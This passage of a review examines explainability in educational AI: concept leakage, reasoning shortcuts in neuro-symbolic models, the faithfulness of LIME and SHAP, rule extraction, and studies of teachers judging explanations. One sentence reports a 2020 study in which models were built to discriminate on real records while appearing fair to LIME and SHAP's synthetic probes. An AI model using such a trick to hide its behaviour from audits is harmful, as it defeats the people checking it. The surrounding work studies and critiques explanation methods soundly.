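An accurate concept can still mislead, because its score can carry information that its name does not cover. This is called concept leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model correctly predicts "skilled" for two AutoThinking players, giving 0.95 to the one who collected a lot of cheese and 0.75 to the other. The concept's accuracy is perfect, since it is measured after the scores are rounded to yes or no. But the final step receives the unrounded scores and can use the difference to predict the result from how much cheese each player collected.

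*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that has to recognise men in photographs. The model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male". Gender similarly fed "learnt knowledge" in the Estonian KBANN, but unlike the hidden team name, it is visible in the published description of the weights.

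A common measure compares the predicted concept with the true one. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses this version and averages it over all concepts:

```
leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; answer)
                  - I(true concept; answer)] / H(answer))
```

H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the true value of "skilled" removes 20 per cent of the uncertainty about a player's result and the predicted score removes 35 per cent, the leakage is 0.15. *CBM-Bench* also measures purity, which is high when each true concept has one predicted concept that matches it much better than any other does.

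Neither measure would detect the swapped bits in XOR. Both compare amounts of information, and a bit that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right. A model can therefore have no leakage and perfect purity while every symbol means the opposite of its name. Only comparing the symbols with true labels would reveal the swap.

Other tests measure accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calculates the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts and counts anything above that as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* takes the concepts least related to the answer and trains one simple classifier on their true labels and another on the model's predictions of them. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predictions contain information that the labels don't.

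*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts so that their names no longer match what the model learns from. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent for images in ten classes. A "label-free" model, which gets its concept scores from CLIP instead of human labels, leaked strongly, as its final step classified images from patterns in the scores. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

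*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the information measure to four designs. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that richer representations tend to leak more because they have more room for extra information. An energy-based model scored lowest, at 0.002. It predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so there was little reason for its concepts to carry anything extra. For the same reason, its concept-based explanation would be the least faithful of the four. Each design was trained only once, so the order of the two highest scores could easily change.

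The choice of method also affects leakage scores, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, developed a measure that uses a classifier to estimate how much information a concept reveals, and found that its stability depended on the choice of classifier. They validated it mainly on artificial data, where they could control the amount of leakage.

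Removing all leakage may not be desirable if the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs deliberately add unnamed units to the bottleneck, and that forcing such a model to use only its named concepts can make it much less accurate. The unnamed units in AutoThinking serve the same purpose. For someone reading an explanation, such units are better than leakage because their weight is visible, whereas a high score for "skills" doesn't show what else it contains.

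### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the driving photographs, labels raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for symbols from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score for answers from 71.4 to 68.2. In the even and odd sums, labels alone left the scores of DeepProbLog and LTN below 1. Adding a penalty that pushes the network to use all the digits about equally often raised them to 88.0 and 98.6. Semantic Loss reached only 41.5 with both labels and the penalty.

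Labelling takes a lot of work because, in the worst case, someone has to annotate every combination of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations, although many of them can't occur in traffic. Vision-language models could supply the labels, but they sometimes misjudge even basic concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the work by giving the network a few labelled examples of each concept and comparing new inputs with them. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, this prevented shortcuts in arithmetic and logic benchmarks but not in the driving photographs. The method works only if the network represents examples of the same concept similarly, which is doubtful for a construct like motivation.

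Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks that share concepts. Marconato and colleagues tried this with a few pairs of digits. Systems that learned only to add scored about zero for symbols, those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78, and those that learned both scored over 98.

The tasks have to complement each other. With the examples 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, asking for the sum and which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut, because the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* recommends asking for the sum and the product, and states that only the correct reading then fits. But reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither result. Asking all three questions would leave only the correct reading. A designer would need to count the readings that fit, since intuition is unreliable even for four digits. Schools have several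 outcomes for the same pupils, such as marks in different subjects, but each new task also needs a trustworthy rule that connects it to the constructs.

Designers can also change how the rules act on the network. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put rules and constraints into a single matrix. They found that design choices like this strongly affect how well a system avoids reasoning shortcuts.

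If a shortcut can't be removed, the system can at least report that a symbol is ambiguous, but ordinary systems do this badly. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) measured calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. On digit sums that determined only the meaning of 0, DeepProbLog had an error of 2 per cent for its answers and 69 per cent for its symbols, so its confidence in an answer didn't show whether the symbols were right.

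BEARS trains several networks to answer correctly but disagree about the symbols. One driving network might mistake pedestrians for red lights, and another might do the reverse. Their averaged predictions have low confidence for both and high confidence for green lights, which every network has to recognise. This reduced the calibration error for symbols from 69 to 37 per cent on the digits and from 84 to 58 per cent on the driving photographs. Training an ensemble of five to ten networks takes five to ten times as long, and on the digits the error for answers rose from 2 to 9 per cent. The method doesn't correct any symbol, and an error of 58 per cent is still large.

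A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose two bits differ, but the data don't determine which is the 1. The network should give "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" a probability of one half each. If it treats the bits as independent and gives each an even chance of being 1, it gives "1 and 1" a probability of one quarter, even though the bits differ. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids this by filling in the symbols step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. Its method identified digits more accurately than BEARS and needs only one model.

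Uncertainty is also useful for deciding what to label. On a task with coloured shapes, requesting labels where the networks in BEARS disagreed most raised concept accuracy above 90 per cent after 50 requests. Using DeepProbLog's own uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random, and accuracy levelled off at about 75 per cent with both. This is a strong case for combining uncertainty estimates with labelling, though shapes are much easier to label than a pupil's state of mind.

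Users' corrections work best when the rules are fixed. If someone changes "red light" to "pedestrian", the program can apply its rules to the corrected symbol and stop the ambulance. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that in a concept bottleneck model with leakage, a correction can make the answer worse. If a teacher replaces a score of 0.75 for "skilled" with 1, the correction removes the hidden information about cheese that the final step had learned to use. Marra and colleagues add that users can correct only concepts they understand. A teacher can see that a light is red, but has no obvious way to tell whether "learnt knowledge" should be 0.4 or 0.6.

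Instead of using these remedies, researchers can name the units after training, as the Estonian team did with its extra unit. This works if the network has learned the right concepts under the wrong labels, because someone can match the concepts to the correct labels. If the network has merged two concepts into one unit, no single name will be right.

### Exact about the rules, wrong about the world

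A coarse explanation such as "red light, therefore stop" can correctly state the rule the program applied but misdescribe what is on the road. Formal proof does not prevent this error. An engineer might prove that a car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is on, but if the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, that symbol never comes on. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't protect pedestrians.

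Checking a symbol therefore requires evidence from outside the model. For the car, a few hundred labelled images of pedestrians and red lights would be enough. For AutoThinking, researchers could give some of the same players a separate test of computational thinking and compare the results with the "skills" unit.

An easier check, which needs no new data, is to train the network ten times and compare the values of "skills" for each player across the runs that predict equally well. If those values differ, the data and rules don't determine what the unit measures, and no explanation should rely on its name. Similar values would be encouraging, but the ten networks could have learned the same shortcut, especially if they all started from the same expert rules.

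## Are built-in explanations more faithful than explanations added afterwards?

A built-in explanation can use misleading names and still describe a model's arithmetic correctly. How much that is worth depends on how faithful an explanation added afterwards would be. In their position paper, Hooshyar and colleagues warn that post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP can be opaque, unstable or unfaithful. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, record its outputs and fit a simpler model to the results. As *NeuroRule* (2026) points out, the explanation stays outside the network. Whether it matches the network depends on which altered inputs the method uses and which simpler model it fits.

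### How LIME gets its weights

When LIME imitates a model around one pupil, the altered copies that most resemble the pupil's record count for more. It looks for the simple model g that minimises:

```
L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)
```

Here f is the original model, π weights each copy by its closeness to the pupil, L is g's weighted error in imitating f, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. If g is a weighted sum, its weights are the explanation.

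LIME's explanation depends on the width of the neighbourhood it samples. Suppose a model predicts a high score for anyone with at least 42 small cheeses, and a teacher asks about a player with 70. If every copy has between 66 and 74 cheeses, every prediction is high and LIME gives cheese a weight of zero. If the copies range from 0 to 74, LIME fits a sloping line to a step, and cheese gets a large weight. The calculation is correct both times, but neither weight shows that the threshold is 42.

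LIME also draws its copies at random, so a second run on the same pupil can give different weights. By default it scores at most ten inputs, according to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*. This limit doesn't affect a model with nine inputs, like AutoThinking's, but in a model with hundreds, nearly all inputs get no score.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds the pupil's actual values one at a time, giving each input credit for the change that follows. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. Suppose a model uses two facts about a pupil to predict how many of four exercises the pupil will solve, and the four combinations are equally common:

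| Uses hints | Works fast | Predicted exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

The average prediction is 1.5, but the prediction for a pupil who uses hints and works fast is 1. If SHAP adds hints first, the expected prediction falls from 1.5 to 1, and adding speed then changes nothing. If it adds speed first, the expected prediction falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and adding hints then raises it to 1. SHAP averages each feature's effect over both orders, which gives hints a score of 0 and speed a score of −0.5.

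The scores add up, since 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. But using hints is enough to fix this pupil's prediction at 1, and working more slowly would not change it. Hints are the only abductive explanation, in the sense used earlier for formal proofs, yet SHAP gives them a score of zero.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the use of Shapley values, the quantities from game theory that SHAP estimates, a case of "provable lack of rigor". The talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (July 2026) presents a corrected version called nuSHAP. The original arithmetic is defensible if the scores are taken only to measure how a pupil's values move the prediction away from the average. But a teacher who asks why the model made this prediction will probably read the scores as a guide to what would change it.

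In practice there is a further approximation. A network can't run with inputs missing, so the common version, KernelSHAP, fills each gap with a random value of that input from the data. It then fits a weighted sum to the results. When it keeps k of the pupil's M real values, the resulting record has the weight:

```
(M - 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M - k))
```

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M. With nine inputs, a record that keeps one or eight real values counts 35 times as much as one that keeps four, because the effect of a single input is clearest when only one input is kept or only one is replaced. There are only 512 ways to keep or replace nine inputs, but with hundreds of inputs the method has to use a sample of the combinations.

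Because KernelSHAP fills each gap separately, it can produce records that no pupil could have. In AutoThinking it might combine 70 small cheeses with almost no arrow commands, although the mouse has to move to collect cheese. The network's output for such a record may reveal little about how it treats real players. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real people's records but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations could hide the discrimination.

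Kessler reports that Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2024, that SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, can fail to improve on random guessing for neural networks. Kessler then calls such explanations mathematically impossible, which overstates the result because a method that can fail may still work on many models. Someone would have to test the methods on a particular school model to know whether they work there.

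### Five explainers and five online courses

A first test is whether different explainers agree. Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022) with five online courses from EPFL, a university in Lausanne: two on digital signal processing and one each on geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. They excluded students whose early grades made failure almost certain, which left 19,805, between 452 and 5,643 per course. For each course they trained a recurrent network to predict who would pass from 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as time spent on problems and videos replayed.

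The team then applied LIME, KernelSHAP, its close variant PermutationSHAP, and two methods that search for changes to a student's record, DiCE and CEM. DiCE looks for small changes that would reverse the prediction, while CEM identifies what must be absent from the record for the prediction to stay the same. Some methods needed half an hour per student, so the team explained the predictions for 100 students from each course. Half of these students had passed and half had failed, and the model's confidence in its predictions ranged from low to high.

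The team compared the explanations using a rank correlation, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked, and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which also depends on how importance is spread among them. The two SHAP methods nearly agreed, as they should. DiCE was fairly close to them, CEM was further away, and LIME was the furthest from all the others. In the first signal-processing course, LIME gave importance only to the second half, while CEM also gave importance to behaviour in week 1.

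When Swamy and colleagues plotted the explanations for all five courses together, the explanations clustered by explainer rather than by course. The team concludes that the choice of explainer affects the importance scores much more than the model or the data do.

Some of this gap is less alarming than it seems. The first signal-processing course lasted ten weeks and so had 420 weekly measures. By default, LIME scores only ten inputs, which would leave the other 410 at zero. Raising that limit might bring LIME closer to the other methods. CEM and DiCE also measure different things from SHAP, so all three could be accurate and still rank the inputs differently. The five networks had the same design and the same 42 measures, so they may really have relied on similar behaviour in every course.

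In another respect, the comparison may understate the problem, because the team took the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores, discarding their signs. Replaying videos could get a large positive score from one explainer and a large negative score from the other, and the comparison would miss the difference.

When explainers disagree, they can't all be answering the same question correctly, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is correct. Swamy and colleagues therefore used an outside standard. The instructor of the first signal-processing course had given them a map of which weeks prepare students for which others. They trained new networks to predict performance on the assignments for weeks 5 and 9, and checked whether the explanations assigned importance to the weeks that taught the prerequisites.

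For week 5, LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all gave some importance to week 4, its prerequisite. For week 9, which builds on weeks 5 and 6, LIME missed the connection, PermutationSHAP found some of it in week 6, and CEM found it in only one measure, the time spent on videos. But this comparison only tests whether the explanations are plausible. A network can predict the week 9 assignment from a student's recent habits without using anything from week 5, in which case LIME's explanation would be the faithful one. Swamy and colleagues observe that recent behaviour seems to predict performance much better than past behaviour.

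The problem also occurs outside education. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah compared local post-hoc explainers on a wide range of text-classification tasks and found that most correlated only loosely with one another.

### Extracted rules as a yardstick

Hooshyar and Yang tried to settle which side was right in *Problems with SHAP and LIME in Interpretable AI for Education* (IEEE Access, 2024), again by modelling players' computational thinking in an educational game. According to the summary in Hooshyar and colleagues' position paper, Hooshyar and Yang extracted rules from a knowledge-based neural network, built a "wrapper" model from those rules, applied several post-hoc methods, including SHAP and LIME, and compared the results with the rules. The post-hoc methods often gave too much importance to less relevant inputs, and the researchers concluded that these methods often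 fail to reflect how the model decides.

The rules can be used to judge other explanations only if they match the model being explained. The summary does not report how often the extracted rules and the network agree. If SHAP and the rules disagree about a network and nobody has measured the rules' fidelity, either could be wrong.

The summary does not make clear whether the explainers were run on the wrapper or on the original network. If they were run on the wrapper, fidelity is not a problem, because the wrapper computes its predictions from the rules. The experiment would then resemble Hao's tests on hand-built networks, in which the correct explanation is known in advance. It would be good evidence about SHAP and LIME on models of this kind, but it would not show whether the rules describe the original network. If the explainers were run on the network itself, the comparison needs the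 missing figure.

Even a perfect set of rules doesn't settle which inputs are "relevant". The published AutoThinking rules show why. Take a player with 70 small cheeses who never used debugging, and suppose, as the rule table suggests, that the inputs are raw counts. The average player has 63 small cheeses and uses debugging 0.8 times. Within the "skills" unit, this gives:

| Measure of importance | Small cheese | Debugging |
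|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.21 | 2.63 |
| Contribution to the sum | 14.7 | 0 |
| Contribution compared with the average player | +1.5 | −2.1 |

Debugging is more than twelve times as important as cheese by weight, but cheese makes the entire contribution here. Applied to this sum, SHAP would give the values in the last row, where the two are similar in size. All three rows are exact, so an explainer that ranked cheese above debugging could look wrong when compared with the weights and still be right about what switched the unit on. A fair comparison has to fix one meaning of importance first, preferably by stating what should happen to the prediction when an input changes.

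The criticism of LIME and SHAP also affects the group's other results. Hooshyar and colleagues used LIME in the AutoThinking study to argue that ordinary networks relied on cheese, and SHAP in the Estonian study to show that the plain network relied on gender. If these methods often misattribute importance, both claims need separate evidence.

### What gets lost when rules are extracted

The AutoThinking rules came from a network's weights. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s, used only a network's behaviour. It ran the trained network on extra, artificial cases and grew a decision tree from its outputs. Unlike a LIME explanation, the tree covers the whole model instead of one case. It looks built in, but it is just as post-hoc, because it imitates the network using only inputs and outputs.

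Rules taken from the weights can be unfaithful too. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules, for example, seldom reproduced their networks' errors. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) says that methods of that generation were designed for small datasets, often produced rules that approximated the network unfaithfully, and are especially unsuitable for deeper networks.

Recent studies still do not routinely report fidelity figures. Stan and colleagues found that evaluation was uneven across the studies they reviewed, and they recommend that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy. They also warn of "surrogate drift", which can affect any set of rules that stands in for a network. If the network is later retrained, the rules may describe a model that is no longer in use. More encouragingly, Agiollo and colleagues report extracting logic programs that are faithful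 and efficient stand-ins for language models on several text tasks.

### Rebuilding a network from its rules

One way around the problem is to discard the original network and run the rules. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie did this in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026). They trained an ordinary network on a medical dataset, fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions, and turned the tree into rules. They then compiled the rules into a new network whose layers compute "and", "or" and comparisons such as "greater than". Finally, they removed rules that contributed little. These are the accuracies:

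| Dataset | Original network | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 0.94 | 0.89 (14 rules) | 0.92 (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 0.77 | 0.72 (31 rules) | 0.73 (8 rules) |

The paper defines fidelity and lists it among its measures but reports no figure for it. The accuracies of the rules and the network still limit how often the two can agree. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. For the tumours, that happens in at least 5 per cent of cases (0.94 − 0.89) and at most 17 per cent (0.06 + 0.11), so the full set of rules agrees with the network on between 83 and 95 per cent. For diabetes, the range is 49 to 95 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rules describe the network.

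Alsowail and colleagues say that the tree only approximates the network, but that the conversion from tree to rules is exact. Their list of rules casts some doubt on the second claim. Two of the 14 tumour rules have a single condition each, one on texture and the other on fractal dimension. Every path through a decision tree starts by testing the same feature, so these rules can't both be complete paths. Perhaps the rules were meant to apply in order, each one only if no earlier rule applied. The rebuilt network evaluates them all together, which could explain why some rules conflict and why removing three of them raised the accuracy to 0.92.

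That gain may also be slightly overstated. The team tried 469 ways of removing one, two or three rules, and the published accuracies are consistent with a test group of 171 patients, 30 per cent of the dataset. These appear to be the same patients used to score the final models. Choosing the best version on the patients used for the final score tends to exaggerate how well that version will do on new patients. The difference between 0.89 and 0.92 is only about five patients.

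Whatever was lost in rebuilding the network, its main advantage is that its predictions come from the listed rules. The rules therefore describe exactly how it decides, and a patient's doctor can see which ones applied. The question is then whether the new network is accurate enough to use, rather than how faithful it is to the old one.

The same is true of the symbolic part of a DeepProbLog system, whose program computes the answer from the network's outputs. A KBANN is a less clear case. Its weights and smooth units account exactly for each prediction, but the rules that Hooshyar and colleagues printed simplify this by treating each unit as on or off. A player's "skills" unit with a value of 0.5 is neither. The rules and the network may differ only slightly, and the team could measure the difference in minutes by running both on the same 85 test players.

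### Should schools use only models that people can read?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, but if the explanation doesn't always match, it is wrong for some people, who have no way of knowing that they are affected. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, wherever these perform comparably.

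The argument has gained support in education. Two members of the team that compared the five explainers later co-wrote *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023), whose title is its conclusion. Pinto, Paquette and Bosch took up the same idea in *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks for Learner Modeling* (2024). Their network detects "gaming the system", which means exploiting the software to get through exercises instead of learning. The data consist of 10,397 short sequences of actions by 59 algebra students, and an expert had labelled 708 of these sequences as gaming.

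A convolutional network slides small filters along a sequence of actions and responds when a filter's pattern appears. The filters normally contain arbitrary decimals, but Pinto and colleagues allow only 0 and 1, so each filter can be read as a list of which actions belong to the pattern. An early version was about as accurate as a model written by hand from an expert's rules. That is a good sign, but the expert's model was readable too. Measuring how much accuracy the restriction loses, if any, would require a comparison with the same network without it.

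The usual objection to Rudin is that interpretable models are less accurate. Hooshyar and colleagues say that simple models such as decision trees and linear regression often predict less well when the relationships in the data are complex, and they propose neural-symbolic models as a way to get both interpretability and accuracy. Stan and colleagues note that some researchers, including Rudin, consider this trade-off a myth. The results in education are mixed. Rule induction was slightly more accurate than the KBANN in one of the Estonian comparisons, but in knowledge tracing, the readable Bayesian models usually predict less well than recurrent networks. Since Rudin's recommendation applies only where performance is comparable, the models need to be compared on the data at hand.

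A better objection is that access to a model's workings doesn't guarantee an explanation anyone can use. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (2025) argues that one must judge a model's interpretability by the explanations people derive from it. It counts a model's parameters and gradients as direct evidence of its workings, unlike the approximations that LIME and SHAP produce. But the gradient scores in Responsible-DKT were direct evidence in this sense and still poorly reflected what its rules do. The AutoThinking weights were public, but the obvious reading, that the bigger weight matters more, was wrong.

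Post-hoc methods are also still useful despite Rudin's argument. A school that has bought a prediction system usually can't rebuild it, and may only be able to run it on new inputs. Stan and colleagues recommend extracting symbols after training in a similar situation, when an institution needs reasons it can put on record but can't retrain the model. If SHAP ranks gender as the most important feature, the school can change the recorded gender for a few hundred pupils and count the predictions that change. The count is reliable even if the SHAP scores aren't, although a low score for gender wouldn't justify skipping the check.

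## Can teachers check these explanations, and has anyone tested it?

A school that can rerun its prediction model can change one fact about a pupil and see whether the prediction changes. Most teachers can't do this, so they can only check the explanation against what they know about the pupil and about teaching. How much they can check this way depends on the level of the explanation.

### What a teacher can judge at each level

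| Part of the explanation | A teacher can judge | A teacher can't judge by looking | A test that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule, such as "three wrong answers in a row mean the pupil has not mastered the skill" | Whether the rule is sound teaching | Whether the model used it for this prediction | Switch the rule off and rerun the model |
| A construct, such as "low motivation" | Whether it fits a pupil they know well | Whether the unit measures motivation, and whether an unnamed unit bypassed it | Compare the unit with a separate measure, or change its value and rerun |
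| An input, such as "got question 5 wrong" | Whether the record is correct, and whether the mistake was a slip | How much the input counted | Change the input and rerun |
| A weight or an unnamed unit | Almost nothing | What it responds to, and how often it decides the result | Analysis by a developer |

A teacher can approve a rule without learning how the model made its prediction. For example, the AutoThinking experts' rule makes sense as teaching, but it leaves out the unnamed units that can produce a high prediction on their own.

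Teachers can check inputs more reliably, because they can compare the record with what happened. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Few-shot Knowledge Tracing*, gave language models between 4 and 16 of a student's past answers and asked them to predict the next result and explain the prediction in words. In one case, GPT-4 mistook a correct answer for a wrong one and then explained the supposed error as a possible gap in the student's understanding. Anyone with the student's paper could catch this mistake, though the explanation seems quite reasonable on its own.

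Some teachers also look first at single questions. In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven mathematics and technology teachers in China how they would judge a test paper from a pupil they did not know. All seven considered how difficult the questions were and which ones the pupil got right. Six also looked for typical errors and for questions that went beyond what the class had covered. All seven wanted to know how an AI system had reached its result, and six said they would challenge a result that conflicted with their own judgment. An explanation that stops at broad constructs would leave out most of the evidence that teachers like these normally use.

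In *Learner Modeling Interpretability and Explainability in Intelligent Adaptive Systems*, Zapata-Rivera and Arslan sort teachers' common questions by how explainable a model has to be to answer them. "How difficult were the tasks for my students?" needs a low to medium level of explainability, while "How reliable are the estimates?" and "What should I do next to help this student?" need a medium to high level. They rate neural-symbolic models as medium, or "grey-box", below decision trees and linear regression, and say that such models need additional methods to become more explainable. This view is more modest than the claim that a symbolic layer alone makes a model transparent. It fits Responsible-DKT, whose scores for single answers came from a post-hoc method.

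### Educators and a deliberately false explanation

The clearest test of educators' judgment used ordinary neural networks. Swamy, Du and colleagues (*Trusting the Explainers*, 2022) interviewed 26 university science and engineering teachers. The first five interviews were pilots, so the results cover the other 21. Each considered two online or partly online courses for which a network predicted who would pass.

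The participants first chose the kinds of student behaviour that they thought best separated passing from failing students. They then saw three bar charts that supposedly explained the network's predictions. One came from LIME and another from SHAP. The researchers made the third by reversing some of another method's output, so that signs of passing appeared as signs of failing. The participants believed that all three came from state-of-the-art methods, and they picked the one they trusted most.

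The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Course | SHAP | LIME | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, fully online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The educators picked the explanation that the researchers had made wrong on purpose in 12 of their 42 choices. Random picking would have produced about 14. As a group, they were therefore barely better than chance at avoiding it. Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both of their courses.

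Swamy and colleagues suggest that people trusted whichever chart matched what they already believed. This is plausible, but their figures give it only limited support: the behaviours participants had picked in advance agreed with their favourite explanation in just 26 per cent of cases.

The participants could not fairly be expected to find the false chart, since they could neither run the network nor look at individual students. Preferring SHAP would not have shown that they could recognise a faithful explanation, because nobody had checked SHAP or LIME against the networks. Picking the most trustworthy of three charts also differs from relying on it to make a decision. Still, the result shows that expertise in a subject does not help much in telling a true account of a model from a false one. The participants were unusually technical educators, many of them from the researchers' own professional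 networks, and a primary school teacher who knows less about statistics would probably not find the task easier.

Despite this, 18 of the 21 came up with at least one idea for improving a course, such as spreading difficult problems more evenly or shortening the videos. An explanation can prompt a good idea even if it is wrong about the model, so a teacher's report that an explanation was useful is weak evidence that it was correct.

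### Preferences and credibility ratings

People also prefer explanations in clear language. In *iLLuMinaTE* (AAAI-25), Swamy, Romano and colleagues used language models to turn the output of LIME and two related methods into advice for students. They tested it with 114 university students, who imagined that the explanations were about their own results. The students preferred the new explanations 89.5 per cent of the time.

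This figure should be compared with the 75 per cent that the language model would have received if students had picked at random, since each choice was between one conventional explanation and three written by the model. Students still preferred the model's explanations, each of which won about 30 per cent of the choices on average, compared with about 10 per cent for the conventional one. However, these choices measure only which explanations students like to read.

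A separate check tested whether each text stuck to the results it was meant to describe. Only 45 per cent of the texts based on LIME did so with one set of instructions, but almost all did with a revised version. A reader who sees only the finished text can't tell whether it matches the results. The check also compares the text with LIME's output, not with the network, so any error in LIME would reach the student undetected.

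The researchers then asked the students which action they would take after reading their preferred explanation, and simulated the effect of that action. Predicted performance rose by 14 to 21 per cent, depending on the underlying method. This gain is a network's prediction for simulated students, not an improvement in anyone's learning. To show that the explanations helped, the researchers would also have to compare these actions with those that students chose without an explanation. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *KTCF*, similarly turn explanations of knowledge tracing into study instructions, and call for future methods that centre on their users.

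Expert ratings can have the same weakness. Frontiers Journals' *Explainable Few-Shot Knowledge Tracing* (2025), a press release about the published version of Li and colleagues' study, reports that expert raters considered the explanations "substantially credible". It doesn't give the number of raters, describe their task or include their scores. Even with those details, credibility ratings would measure plausibility. The explanation of the answer that GPT-4 had misread would also seem credible to a rater who didn't check the record.

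### Trainee teachers who could change the answers

Wei and colleagues came closer to testing an explanation with several levels. Their system, XIA, estimates how well a pupil has mastered each skill. A table prepared in advance links every question to the skills it requires. A neural network combines this table with estimates of the pupil's proficiency, the question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. None of the network's weights are negative, so higher proficiency cannot lower the predicted chance of a correct answer.

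Wei and colleagues call this cognitive diagnosis, not neural-symbolic AI, but the two have much in common because the model contains named skills and a structure that people supplied. A teacher can look at the estimate for a skill or the answers behind it.

XIA also lets a teacher change a pupil's answers and see how the model's estimate of mastery changes. In one example, a pupil answers the first of three questions correctly and the other two incorrectly, and the model estimates mastery at 40 per cent. If the teacher changes the first answer to incorrect and the second to correct, the estimate falls to 34 per cent, which shows that the first question affects the estimate more than the second. A teacher who disagrees with an estimate can enter a different one and see which answers the model would then predict.

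The swap is an intervention because the system calculates a new estimate from the changed answers. The teacher can therefore check how much an answer mattered instead of relying on the explanation. Responsible-DKT could offer the same feature.

The study randomly divided 21 trainee teachers into three groups of seven. One group worked without the tool, one saw only statistics about the test, and one saw both the statistics and the explanations. Before and after trying the system, the trainees used pupils' answers to estimate the pupils' mastery on a scale from 0 to 1.

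| Group | Average reduction in error | p-value for the change within the group |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.013 | 0.55 |
| Statistics only | 0.033 | 0.45 |
| Statistics and explanations | 0.063 | 0.009 |

Only the group with explanations improved significantly, but the difference between it and the group without the tool could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46), so this result does not establish that the explanations caused the improvement. Seven people per group is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with explanations improved significantly more than both other groups on a questionnaire about the purposes of assessment, but this measured teachers' views of assessment, not the quality of their judgments.

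A deeper problem with the measure of error is that a teacher who learned to think like the model would appear to become more accurate, even where the model was wrong. Nobody can observe a pupil's mastery directly, so Wei and colleagues estimated the "true" values from about 25 answers per skill, using the same kind of model that powers the tool. They did check that these values broadly followed the share of questions pupils got right.

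The interviews suggest how this could happen. One participant wondered why the estimate stayed at 70 per cent even when every answer was correct. A teacher who accepted this tendency in the model would lower their own estimates for such pupils, and might then score better against a standard with the same tendency. Another participant, who had put a pupil's mastery at 30 per cent, began to doubt their own evaluation when the system showed that this would imply all wrong answers. The doubt may have been justified, but the study can't establish this because it included no cases in which the researchers knew the model was wrong.

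No published study appears to have had teachers evaluate the explanations of a system described as neural-symbolic at more than one level. A small study could be easy to miss because the research is scattered across education and computer science, but other work suggests that the gap is real. The Estonian team proposed an evaluation with teachers as a future step. In *Toward the Alignment of Understandability, Reasoning, and Explainability in TEL*, a research poster on technology-enhanced learning, Klein calls current approaches to explainable AI "model centric" and plans surveys and design workshops with teachers.

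### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

If the missing study were run and experienced teachers agreed with a KBANN's explanations, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. As in the Estonian study, much of the match with theory would have been built in before training, so the teachers would be recognising their own theory.

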